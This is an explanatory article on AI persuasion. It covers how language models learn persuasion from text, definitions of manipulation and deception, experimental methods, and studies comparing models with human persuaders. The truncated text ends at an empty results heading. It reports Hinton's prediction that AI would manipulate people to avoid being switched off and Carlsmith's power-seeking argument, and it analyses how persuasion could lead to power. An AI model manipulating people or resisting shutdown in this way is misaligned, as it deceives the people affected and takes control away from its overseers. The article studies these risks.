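# AI persuasion and whether knowledge learned from text becomes real influence

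## What language models learn from text, and what counts as persuading someone

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Most current research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn about persuasion mostly from written records of people persuading one another, including the work of advertisers, campaigners and fundraisers. Whether this gives them real influence over people, or only the ability to talk fluently about influence, depends on what a model learns from text and on what counts as persuasion, which is harder to define than it seems.

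### From text to a model that talks

Developers build a language model in two stages. The longer one, pretraining, uses a very large body of text, often hundreds of billions of words according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive models. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that takes a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a fundraising letter contains the words "Please give what you can", and the model receives the passage up to "you". If it gives "can" a probability of 0.5, the training procedure scores the error as −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the error would be about 0.11. The procedure then adjusts the numbers in the network slightly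 to make the error smaller, and repeats this with more text. The model is never told what a letter or a donor is, but its predictions improve as it learns useful regularities in the text, including the ways people address, flatter, press and refuse one another.

After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or keep to one side of a conversation. Developers shape that behaviour in post-training, first by training the model on example conversations and then through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, people or other models score the model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers can use any score they can collect. Jones and Bergen point out that developers could reward persuasion itself, measured by click-through rates or agreement in conversation, and that a model trained this way might find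 arguments that work for reasons its developers cannot understand.

The prompt, which comes last, is the text the model receives when someone uses it, including any instructions the chatbot's operator has hidden from the user. It doesn't change the numbers in the network. When a chatbot argues for a donation, Jones and Bergen see at least three possible origins of the behaviour: examples in the pretraining text, rewards in later training, or an instruction in the prompt that the model has learned to follow. The argument looks the same in all three cases, so a persuasive chatbot is not by itself evidence that it learned to persuade from the pretraining text.

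### Advice about people and examples of people

Text contains two kinds of knowledge about persuading people, and the term "textual social knowledge" covers both. The first is stated advice, found in handbooks of rhetoric, sales manuals and psychology articles on why people return favours. The second is recorded examples, such as debates, sales letters, sermons and arguments in comment threads, where people try to persuade one another without discussing technique.

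A model can repeat a piece of advice ("tell donors about one person, not a statistic") without being able to write a letter that follows it well. Example letters show much of what advisers leave out, such as tone, the order of the points, and how long to wait before asking for money. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google researchers, draws a similar line between kinds of model output. It covers campaign text that a user could send out unchanged, but not explanations of which persuasive strategies exist.

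Persuasive text rarely comes with a reliable record of whether it worked. A sales letter shows what the seller wrote, but seldom whether anyone bought. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, so the model learns to imitate the letters people actually write, many of which are clumsy. There are exceptions, such as online forums where people who post an opinion mark the replies that changed it, and developers can use collections of these exchanges in later training. Still, pretraining gives a model far more practice at predicting how persuaders write than how readers respond.

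Language models also learn about the subject under discussion. Jones and Bergen note that a model's training text includes little-known facts and unusual versions of common views that few people would know. A chatbot could win an argument about homeless shelters because it can cite the budget figures, even if it doesn't understand its listener especially well.

### One appeal, written five ways

Persuasion means intentionally changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, without force. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) draw on communication research to define it similarly, as intentional, non-coercive influence through symbols, typically language. Jones and Bergen add that the target can in principle resist it. Some philosophers use the word only for honest argument, but AI research mostly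 uses it more broadly, to include some manipulation.

Suppose a night shelter wants a woman called Anna to donate £20. Its letter might read: "We turned people away on forty nights last winter. £20 keeps one bed open for one night. Our accounts are enclosed." This is rational persuasion because it gives Anna relevant facts and reasons that she can check, and lets her weigh them herself.

Now suppose the letter reads: "Everyone else on your street has given. We would hate you to be the one who didn't." Anna may donate without a thought for the shelter. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement rather than informing it, and this looks like a plain example, though philosophers have struggled to say why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups. The first holds that manipulation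 bypasses reason, often by staying hidden, but Anna can see what the letter is meant to do. The second holds that it is trickery, but the letter may contain no falsehood. The third holds that it is pressure short of coercion, which fits the letter but not a manipulator who quietly feeds someone's groundless fears without pressing them. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, writes that a wide philosophical theory of manipulation is still lacking. The working definition above covers these cases but leaves "exploiting" rather vague.

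The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving someone therefore requires success, unlike lying. If the shelter tells Anna "Your £20 will buy a coat for Daniel, who is nineteen", knowing that there is no Daniel, it has lied to her, but it has deceived her only if she believes the story. Both El-Sayed and colleagues and Jones and Bergen treat deception as one kind of manipulation.

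Two further letters change the consequences of Anna's choice without changing her opinion of the shelter. "Give us £20 or we tell your employer about your debts" is coercion, the use of force or threats to control what a person does. "Give us £20 and we will send you a concert ticket" is trade, and Anna can accept it while thinking the shelter useless. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* explains the usual test: a threat proposes to make someone worse off for not complying, and an offer proposes to make someone better off for complying. The result depends on what "worse" and "better" are measured against. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some service. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Some philosophers hold that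 offers can coerce too, when they leave a desperate person no acceptable alternative.

The five letters are more clear-cut than real ones. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites health evidence and shames the client's body in the same session.

A sixth letter is harder to place: "Last winter every bed was full on every night we opened, and people slept outside our door." This is all true, but the letter leaves out that the shelter opened on only nine nights and that the council has since paid for sixty new beds nearby. On the usual definition, the writer has not lied, because a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes is false. If he meant Anna to conclude that the shortage continues, and she does, he has deceived her with true statements, which philosophers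 call paltering. If he only hoped she would not ask, she is ignorant rather than mistaken, and philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant counts as deception. *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, a conceptual map for ethics, discusses spin and partial truths separately. Jones and Bergen use the selective use of facts as their example of where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

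Regulators have to judge such letters before philosophers settle the question. The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025), which covers charitable fundraising in the United Kingdom, says that appeals must not mislead, including by leaving out information. The sixth letter would probably break that rule. The same difficulty arises well beyond charities, because any person or machine told to argue one side will select facts.

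The word "intentionally" is also hard to apply to language models, because researchers dispute whether they have intentions at all. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) studies persuasive techniques that appear in ordinary chatbot advice when nobody has asked for persuasion, and a definition that requires intent does not clearly cover these. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining persuasive output as output likely to convince, whatever produced it. The problem mostly disappears in experiments where researchers instruct the model to change a participant's mind, because the researchers have the intention.

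### Influence and power

Influence, the broadest of these terms, is changing someone's beliefs or behaviour by any of the means above. Power, as used below, is a lasting ability to get things done through or over other people.

If the honest letter convinces Anna that cities should pay for shelters, its writer has influenced her, but he does not yet have the power to get anything done. She may forget, she may never have a say in the matter, and his next request starts more or less from scratch. That would change if Anna chaired the council's housing committee, if she came to trust him enough to act on every letter, or if the same letter persuaded forty thousand people at once. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, uses "power" more widely. He counts manipulation as a form of power because it gets a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. This makes any successful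 manipulation power by definition, while the narrower usage leaves how manipulation leads to power as a question for evidence.

### How experiments measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for shelters. They ask people to rate the statement "The city should pay for more shelter beds" from 0 (disagree completely) to 100 (agree completely), before and after a ten-minute conversation with the chatbot. The researchers cannot attribute the whole change to the chatbot's arguments, because people's answers vary when they are asked the same question twice, and some participants guess what result the researchers hope for and answer accordingly.

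The remedy is to add a comparison group and randomly assign who hears the arguments. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. An active control group also spends ten minutes with the chatbot, but on an unrelated topic such as houseplants, so any change caused by chatting with a machine or answering the questions twice affects both groups. The effect of the arguments is the extra change in the group that heard them. The numbers in the following example are invented.

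| Invented data | Shelter conversation | Houseplant conversation (active control) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 200 |
| Average rating before | 50 | 50 |
| Average rating after | 61 | 53 |
| People who gave part of a £5 bonus to a shelter | 60 | 40 |

The shelter group moved 11 points and the control group 3, so the effect is 11 − 3 = 8 percentage points (pp). A different 400 people would have given a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If individual changes have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 20 points in each group, the standard error of the effect is √(20²/200 + 20²/200) = 2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 4 to 12 points. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.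 An interval that included zero would mean the data are compatible with no effect.

An average also doesn't show how many people shifted. An average of eight points could mean that everyone shifted by eight, or that one person in ten shifted by eighty and the rest not at all.

Ratings measure an attitude effect, which is a change in what people say they think, while the last row of the table shows a behaviour effect, a change in what they do. In the shelter group 30% gave money, against 20% in the control group, a difference of 10 percentage points. The earlier 8 points were on a rating scale, so the two figures do not show that the conversation changed behaviour more than opinion. The interval around the 10 is also wider, from about 2 to 18, because a yes-or-no outcome from 200 people per group gives a less precise estimate.

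Researchers often report yes-or-no outcomes as an odds ratio. The odds of giving are the number of people who gave divided by the number who did not, which is 60/140, or 0.43, in the shelter group and 40/160, or 0.25, in the control group. The odds ratio is 0.43/0.25, or about 1.7, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.1 to 2.7. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The shelter group was 1.5 times as likely to give (30% against 20%), though it is easy to misread the odds ratio as meaning 1.7 times as likely. A rise from 2% to 3.4% also has an odds ratio of about 1.7, so readers need the starting rate to judge practical importance.

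Some studies measure decisions rather than opinions or gifts. Marusich and colleagues had people judge, for example, whether a given student would pass a course. Some participants saw only an AI prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. The study measured how often people followed the prediction and how often they were right. The comparison group matters as much here as in the shelter example. Comparing with people who see only the prediction shows what the explanation adds. Comparing with people who have a conversation about houseplants shows whether the arguments had any effect, and comparing with people who talk with a human persuader would show whether the AI persuades better than a person.

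Researchers can't tell from a rating or a donation how the change came about. The letter with the accounts and the letter about the neighbours could each bring in £20, so a researcher who wants to tell rational persuasion from manipulation has to read what the chatbot wrote and check whether it was true.

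## The argument that learning from text can give an AI real influence

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023, partly to speak about the dangers of AI. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him telling a conference that month that language models could learn to manipulate people "by reading all the novels that ever were and everything Machiavelli ever ...". He argued that systems much smarter than people would manipulate them without their noticing, so a system that couldn't act directly could get people to act for it. He said that someone who can manipulate people can invade a building in Washington without going there, apparently alluding to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

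By October 2023 he had predicted on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI systems would manipulate people to avoid being switched off (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*). TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quotes a later version, in which models have learned manipulation "by example", from predicting the next word in documents on the web, because people manipulate one another there so often.

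The later version is more convincing because the web is full of recorded examples, while Machiavelli's *The Prince* is largely advice, which a model could repeat without being able to follow it. Novels fall in between, because they show manipulators at work, often word by word, but the novelist decides whether the victim gives in. Hinton made these claims in talks and interviews and did not test where a model's skill comes from. The models he feared would be both widely read and much smarter than people, and he did not separate how much each trait would contribute.

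Two years before Hinton proposed a source for the skill, Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explained why it would matter if an AI had it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines a six-premise argument that AI systems pursuing power against their developers' intentions could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the probability of this happening at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, business, military and political strategy, and social persuasion or manipulation.

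Besides skill at these tasks, Carlsmith requires that the system make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. It must also have strategic awareness, meaning that these models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests that such a system could answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as humans can, and would use the same knowledge when making plans. He also warns that going from seeking power to getting it is "non-trivial", because a system would face monitoring, competition and human resistance.

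### From reading to power in five steps

Neither Hinton nor Carlsmith sets out every step between learning from text and gaining power. The argument needs at least these five premises:

1. Text records much of what people know about moving others, and models trained on it acquire that knowledge.
2. Models move people as well as people do, or better.
3. They do so because of that knowledge.
4. The effect reaches what people do, and reaches many people.
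5. Other routes to power can be gained in the same way, or by means of persuasion.

Premises 1 to 3 support a weak conclusion, that learning from text can yield working social skill. All five support a strong conclusion, that it can yield power. For illustration, someone who is 80% confident in each premise, given the ones before it, should be about 51% confident that the first three are all true (0.8³) and 33% confident that all five are (0.8⁵). The premises can also be true to different degrees. For example, a chatbot might influence people's small donations but not how they vote.

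Experiments can test premise 2 directly, and in 2026 they found AI systems more persuasive than expert humans. That result does not establish premise 3. A chatbot might win an argument about shelters by citing budget figures. It probably learned those figures from text too, but they are knowledge of the subject, whereas Hinton described knowledge of people. The difference matters for predicting what else a model can do, because knowing how to influence people might also help it negotiate or organise, while knowing facts about shelters would not.

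Premise 5 covers two possibilities. A model might learn to negotiate the way it learned to persuade, from records of people negotiating. Or it might persuade a skilled negotiator to act on its behalf, without ever learning to negotiate itself. Hinton's remark about levers describes the second possibility, which depends less on the model's other skills but more on its persuasion, because the person has to keep cooperating until the job is finished.

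### What models pick up from persuasive writing

Premise 1 is partly a claim about text, and text records persuasion unevenly. Sermons, adverts and online arguments leave a permanent record, but a fundraiser's pause on the telephone or the way a canvasser steps back from the door mostly doesn't. Experts may also be unable to write down what they do. *The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949) gives the example of a witty person who can make good jokes and recognise bad ones but cannot state a recipe for them. Aristotle extracted the rules of correct reasoning from people who were already reasoning, and Izaak Walton did the same for anglers in his book on fishing. If practice came before theory in persuasion too, that would explain why handbooks leave out part of what good persuaders know.

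Premise 1 is also a claim about models, and some of the evidence for it is easy to collect. If a current chatbot is shown the letter telling Anna that everyone else on her street has given, it will usually identify the threat of embarrassment and the appeal to what others do, which psychologists call social proof. It can also write a similar appeal for a school library, though some chatbots may object to the pressure. Poungpeth and colleagues found such techniques in ordinary chatbot advice, even though nobody had asked for them.

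This evidence has two gaps. Some of the ability may come from post-training, and a letter can use social proof perfectly and still raise no money.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The second gap is an example of Ryle's famous distinction between knowing that something is the case, such as that people give more when their neighbours give, and knowing how to do something, such as getting a particular neighbour to give. Ryle rejected the view that doing a thing intelligently means first consulting the right propositions and then acting on them. He pointed out that people can also consult propositions well or badly, since they have to choose the relevant maxim from thousands and fit it to the case. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of this kind, nobody could ever begin. His example was a soldier who accepts all the strategic principles of the Prussian military theorist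 Clausewitz but is still no general until he can apply them.

On this view, a model that has learned Machiavelli's advice is like the soldier. Ryle's objection would be serious if Hinton's claim depended on books of advice.

This objection has much less force against learning by example. Ryle thought people can often learn a truth at once by being told it, but learn skills gradually through training. Pretraining is more like this training. It makes a great many tiny corrections to the model, each after the model tries to continue a real piece of writing, rather than giving it a list of maxims. A fundraiser's letter, for example, contains her choices whether or not she could have explained them.

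A bigger problem is that pretraining's corrections don't depend on whether the writing persuades anyone. According to Ryle, skilled people detect and correct their own lapses and build on their successes. Pretraining makes no correction when Anna throws the letter away, so it teaches the model to write as persuaders write. Later training that rewards successful persuasion would teach the model to persuade, but a model that gained its ability this way would be weak evidence for premise 1.

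Philosophers still dispute Ryle's distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, his opponents, known as intellectualists, hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." Intellectualists have to explain why the learner, who now knows a true proposition about how to swim, still can't swim. Many reply that the learner lacks a practical way of representing the proposition. The intellectualist Carlotta Pavese compares such a representation to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out.

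Premise 1 does not depend on which side is right, because both agree that the learner by the pool cannot swim. It does depend on whether a model can learn something practical from training. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, a system knows a rule tacitly if a single internal state is the common cause of all the behaviour that follows the rule, even if the system cannot put the rule into words. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions, but Budding argues that features of language models' design allow them to. If she is right, a model might know in this sense that a request works better after a favour. Her argument is about what kind of knowledge is possible, so it does not show that any model has this particular piece.

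Asking the model to explain itself may not help either. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested language models on choosing settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and on tuning the settings of a training procedure. He compared how often the models' actions improved the result with how often their explanations matched what was happening. The rate of successful action was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of accurate explanation in the task where the causes were mostly hidden, and 30 points lower in the task where they were mostly visible. The confidence interval around this 61-point swing is wide, from 33 to 91 points, and he does not claim that the pattern holds beyond these two tasks.

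Persuasion looks more like the task with hidden causes, because a reader's reasons are hard to observe. If the pattern carried over, a chatbot might raise money for the shelter while wrongly explaining why its letters work. How well it explained social proof would then be poor evidence of how well it could persuade.

Ryle suggests a better test. He treats a skill as a disposition, which shows in what someone would do across many situations, including new ones. A parrot might repeat a witty remark at the right moment, but nobody would credit it with a sense of humour. For Ryle, the humorist differs from the parrot in having this disposition, not in performing some extra, hidden act. One good letter therefore proves little about a model's skill, but good results with hundreds of different people on unfamiliar topics would be evidence of it, whatever is going on inside the network.

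### The octopus on the telegraph line

A stronger objection is that no amount of text could give a model real knowledge of people, or of anything else. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define the form of language as anything observable about it, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation between a form and something outside language, usually what the speaker intends. They write it as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that e can be used to evoke. For example, one pair consists of "Please give what you can" and the shelter's wish that Anna donate. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Pretraining supplies an enormous number of expressions but no intents, so they conclude that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn M.

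They illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

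At first A notices nothing. She and B mostly trade small news to pass the evenings, and Bender and Koller accept that the octopus could imitate this, since such messages serve a social purpose and only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks B how his turned out. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to send congratulations when A wrote about similar things, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but according to Bender and Koller, the reply has meaning only because she gives it one. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs B for help making a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to tell her.

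Bender and Koller put a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, largely because they have learned from many people's writing about bears, sticks and emergencies, while the octopus overheard only two islanders. Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text, so it does not strictly apply to these chatbots, whose makers also train them with human feedback and often images.

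Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads Bender and Koller's argument as implying that harder questions would necessarily expose shallow understanding in models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 too. Bender and Koller do predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". This prediction is hard to refute, because whenever a model passes one test, someone can propose a more sensitive one.

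Other writers doubt that meaning needs direct contact with things. *Meaning without reference in large language models (2022)* argues that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, that is, its connections with other concepts, and that language models probably capture important parts of this role. On this account, the octopus has some understanding, with gaps. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis (2026)* compares text models, which represent words as lists of numbers, with vision models, which do the same for images. It reports a mapping from the text lists to the image lists that is precise enough to retrieve a visual concept from its textual representation alone. Text therefore seems to preserve much of the structure of the world people write about. Whether that amounts to understanding is disputed, but premise 1 can hold either way.

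### Why persuasion suits a system that learned from text

The octopus fails with the bear because its advice has to work on real sticks and bears, while persuasion only has to work on A. Suppose the octopus, still posing as B, wants A to stop lighting fires on the beach. It has intercepted years of messages in which B asked A for things and she agreed, refused or changed the subject. From these it may have learned that she resists orders but gives way after an apology. It can write the apology and the request without knowing what a fire is. If A then puts the fire out, the octopus has succeeded by the usual measure of persuasion.

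The same is true of a language model. It learned from text and acts by producing text, so it never has to turn words into movements or materials. The listener's contribution to meaning helps it persuade, though Bender and Koller treat that contribution as a reason to deny that the octopus understands. *The Vector Grounding Problem (2023)* describes the meaning of the octopus's messages as intuitively lying in the eye of the beholder, and the beholder is the person whose mind the persuader wants to change. Listeners don't need to mistake the program for a person, either. Bender and Koller recall that people formed attachments to ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s, even when they knew it was a program.

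Persuasion also depends less on truth than building things does. A badly designed catapult won't throw coconuts, but a false statement about a shelter can raise money until somebody checks it. A model writing for the shelter won't have learned from pretraining how many people the shelter turned away last winter. It must get the figure from the prompt, look it up, leave it out or invent it, and an invented figure might persuade Anna just as well.

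Even so, the octopus would have trouble with some kinds of persuasion. If A writes that she is lighting the fires because a ship has appeared on the horizon, past exchanges about fires may not help it. Much persuasion between people also depends on things other than words, such as friendship, a uniform or a shared meal. And because the octopus never sees the beach, it can learn which messages lead A to type "All right, I'll put it out", but not whether she does. A model that learned from written replies has the same difficulty, since most of its evidence is about what makes people say yes. Premise 4 concerns whether they then act.

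If a model persuades people well, this supports premise 1 in the domain where text is most useful. Because conditions there are favourable, it is weaker evidence about running an organisation or holding an office, where a persuader has to keep track of money, deadlines and other people's promises over months.

### Ability, inclination and awareness

None of the five premises concerns what a model tends to do of its own accord. When the shelter tells a chatbot to write to its supporters and donations rise, the chatbot has shown that it can persuade. The shelter chose the goal, and its staff know why they want the money. Most persuasion experiments work the same way, with researchers choosing the goal.

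Inclination is a tendency to persuade people, without being asked, in order to bring about some further result. Evidence of it would have to show a model continuing to push people towards the same outcome when nobody gave it that goal, or when its instructions ruled it out. The persuasive phrasing that Poungpeth and colleagues examined is not enough to show this, because a chatbot that flatters someone into going for a run may be imitating the way people give advice, without any further goal.

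Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness requires a model to have good enough knowledge of the world and to use it in making plans. A chatbot that has learned from text can probably explain how a charity's treasurer might gradually take control of the charity. But Carlsmith notes that a system like GPT-3, a text predictor that OpenAI released in 2020, might write an excellent business plan when prompted. It would still not count as a planner, because it is not producing the plan in order to choose its own actions. So a well-informed answer about power is evidence of only part of strategic awareness.

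Hinton's prediction about the off switch requires all three properties. A system that talks its operators out of shutting it down must be able to persuade them, be disposed to try, and represent what a shutdown would prevent. On Hinton's account, AI systems learn to manipulate people by reading, but their reason to do so comes from goals that people build in or that the systems set for themselves. Brown quotes his worry that someone will "wire into them the ability to create their own subgoals", after which a system would quickly find that more control helps with almost any goal.

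The strong conclusion could therefore be true of a model that has no inclination to gain power and doesn't understand what power is for. The power would then go to whoever wrote the model's instructions. If the shelter's chatbot raised a million pounds, the shelter would decide how to spend it.

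## Are language models as persuasive as people?

Premise 2 is that language models are at least as persuasive as people. Until 2026, the evidence mostly indicated that they were equally persuasive. Much of it came from experiments in which people read one short message from a model that is now several generations old. In 2026, researchers compared newer models with champion debaters and professional canvassers in live text conversations, and the models were clearly more persuasive.

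### The earlier picture

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined the results of separate studies into one estimate in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They searched five databases up to May 2025 for experiments that directly compared persuasive text written by models and by people. Only seven studies met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons in total. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

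Some studies measured persuasion on a five-point agreement scale, others with a rating from 0 to 100, and one by how often people took the persuader's advice. To put the results on one scale, Hölbling and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. A positive g here means that the models were more persuasive. The combined estimate was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09 and a p-value of .530, so a gap at least this large would turn up about half the time even if models and people were equally persuasive. In the invented shelter experiment, where ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, a g of 0.02 would be a difference of 0.4 points out of 100.

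The 12 results behind the average differ a lot, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between them was not due to chance differences between samples. Models probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others, so the researchers tried to find out which. Neither the model, the topic nor the format (one message or a conversation) made a statistically significant difference when they tested it alone. In a single regression, the three together explained about 82% of the variation between studies. Relative to people, models did much better in conversations than in single messages, by 0.49 on the g scale, and somewhat better on health than on politics.

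That regression should be read with great caution, as the paper itself warns. It estimated six numbers from 12 results and found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuade better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The data could hardly separate the effect of a better model from the effect of using conversations instead of single messages. All five comparisons with the GPT-3 family used single messages, and all three with Claude used conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health.

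Debates judged by readers gave similar results. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B argue against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Five raters read each debate without knowing who had written which side, chose a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities. The model won 256 of 500 verdicts (51.2%), and its average score ranked sixth among the 21 debaters.

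Llama 3.1 scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most matters of substance, such as evidence and originality. The raters' own opinions tended to shift towards whichever side they thought had won. The paper appeared in May 2026, but Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the results are for an older generation of models.

### Paying people to persuade

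Many early comparisons are open to the complaint that the human persuaders had little reason to try. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by paying the human persuaders for success. It is one of the few among the seven studies in the meta-analysis that found a clear advantage for AI.

The researchers recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest discussed each question in a live text chat, either with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with another participant, who earned a bonus for every answer that went the way they were arguing. For each question,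 the software secretly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not help them.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). These rates look high partly because people would have picked many of the answers anyway, so the comparison with people who worked alone is more informative. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of questions right. Claude changed that figure more than human persuaders did, whether it was helping or misleading people. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with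 a human.

The result was less secure than the paper's original title, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, suggested. When the team repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, its overall lead was small enough to be chance (62.6% against 59.3%, p = .073), although it was significantly better than the human persuaders at misleading people. The team also compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment instead of recruiting new ones, which weakens the comparison.

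Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question, but Claude lost about one point with each further question while the humans held steady. The loss came mostly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it makes sense that people would trust an adviser less after it had confidently told them something false.

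Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the humans, and used more words that claim complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Liu and colleagues found that these words statistically accounted for part of Claude's lead. This may not hold generally, because in the 2026 experiments the AI used fewer such words than its human rivals and still beat them.

The humans in this study had a reason to try, but they were ordinary members of the public writing two or three short lines. The study doesn't show how the same model compares with professional persuaders, which a campaign manager would want to know.

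### Experts against AI

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether language models are as persuasive as people. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems. They ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and published their plans before collecting the data. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. Studies 1 to 3 measured opinions, and Study 4 measured donations to charity.

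In Studies 1 to 3, a persuadee first rated one of ten positions on British policy on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A web application then randomly assigned the persuadee to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an active control, a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The human persuaders were logged in at the same time, waiting for a partner. The conversation lasted two to ten turns, typically about 14 minutes, and the persuadee then rated the position again. Nobody told the persuadees whether they were talking to a person.

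The AI side consisted of six models from four companies: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that earlier experiments had found most effective for changing opinions. The human side had four groups, and the researchers gave the stronger ones a good deal of help:

- **Random laypeople.** 132 Prolific workers, roughly representative of the UK population, earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth. They had no preparation.
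- **Selected laypeople.** 1,154 Prolific workers competed in a four-round tournament over three weeks, and the researchers invited roughly the best tenth to Study 1. The 87 who took part earned £24 an hour.
- **Elite debaters.** All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. They earned £30 an hour, including about eight hours of paid research, and had three weeks' notice. They also voted on which policy positions to argue, choosing the ones they expected to argue best, and the other human groups had to use the same ones.
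- **Professional canvassers.** 19 people from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, earned £140 an hour in Study 3. They received the issues a week ahead.

All the groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, worth £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone who moved people half as far as the AI did would get £7.50. The debaters averaged about £8.50, which suggests they moved people a little over half as far as the AI did.

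### What the experiments found

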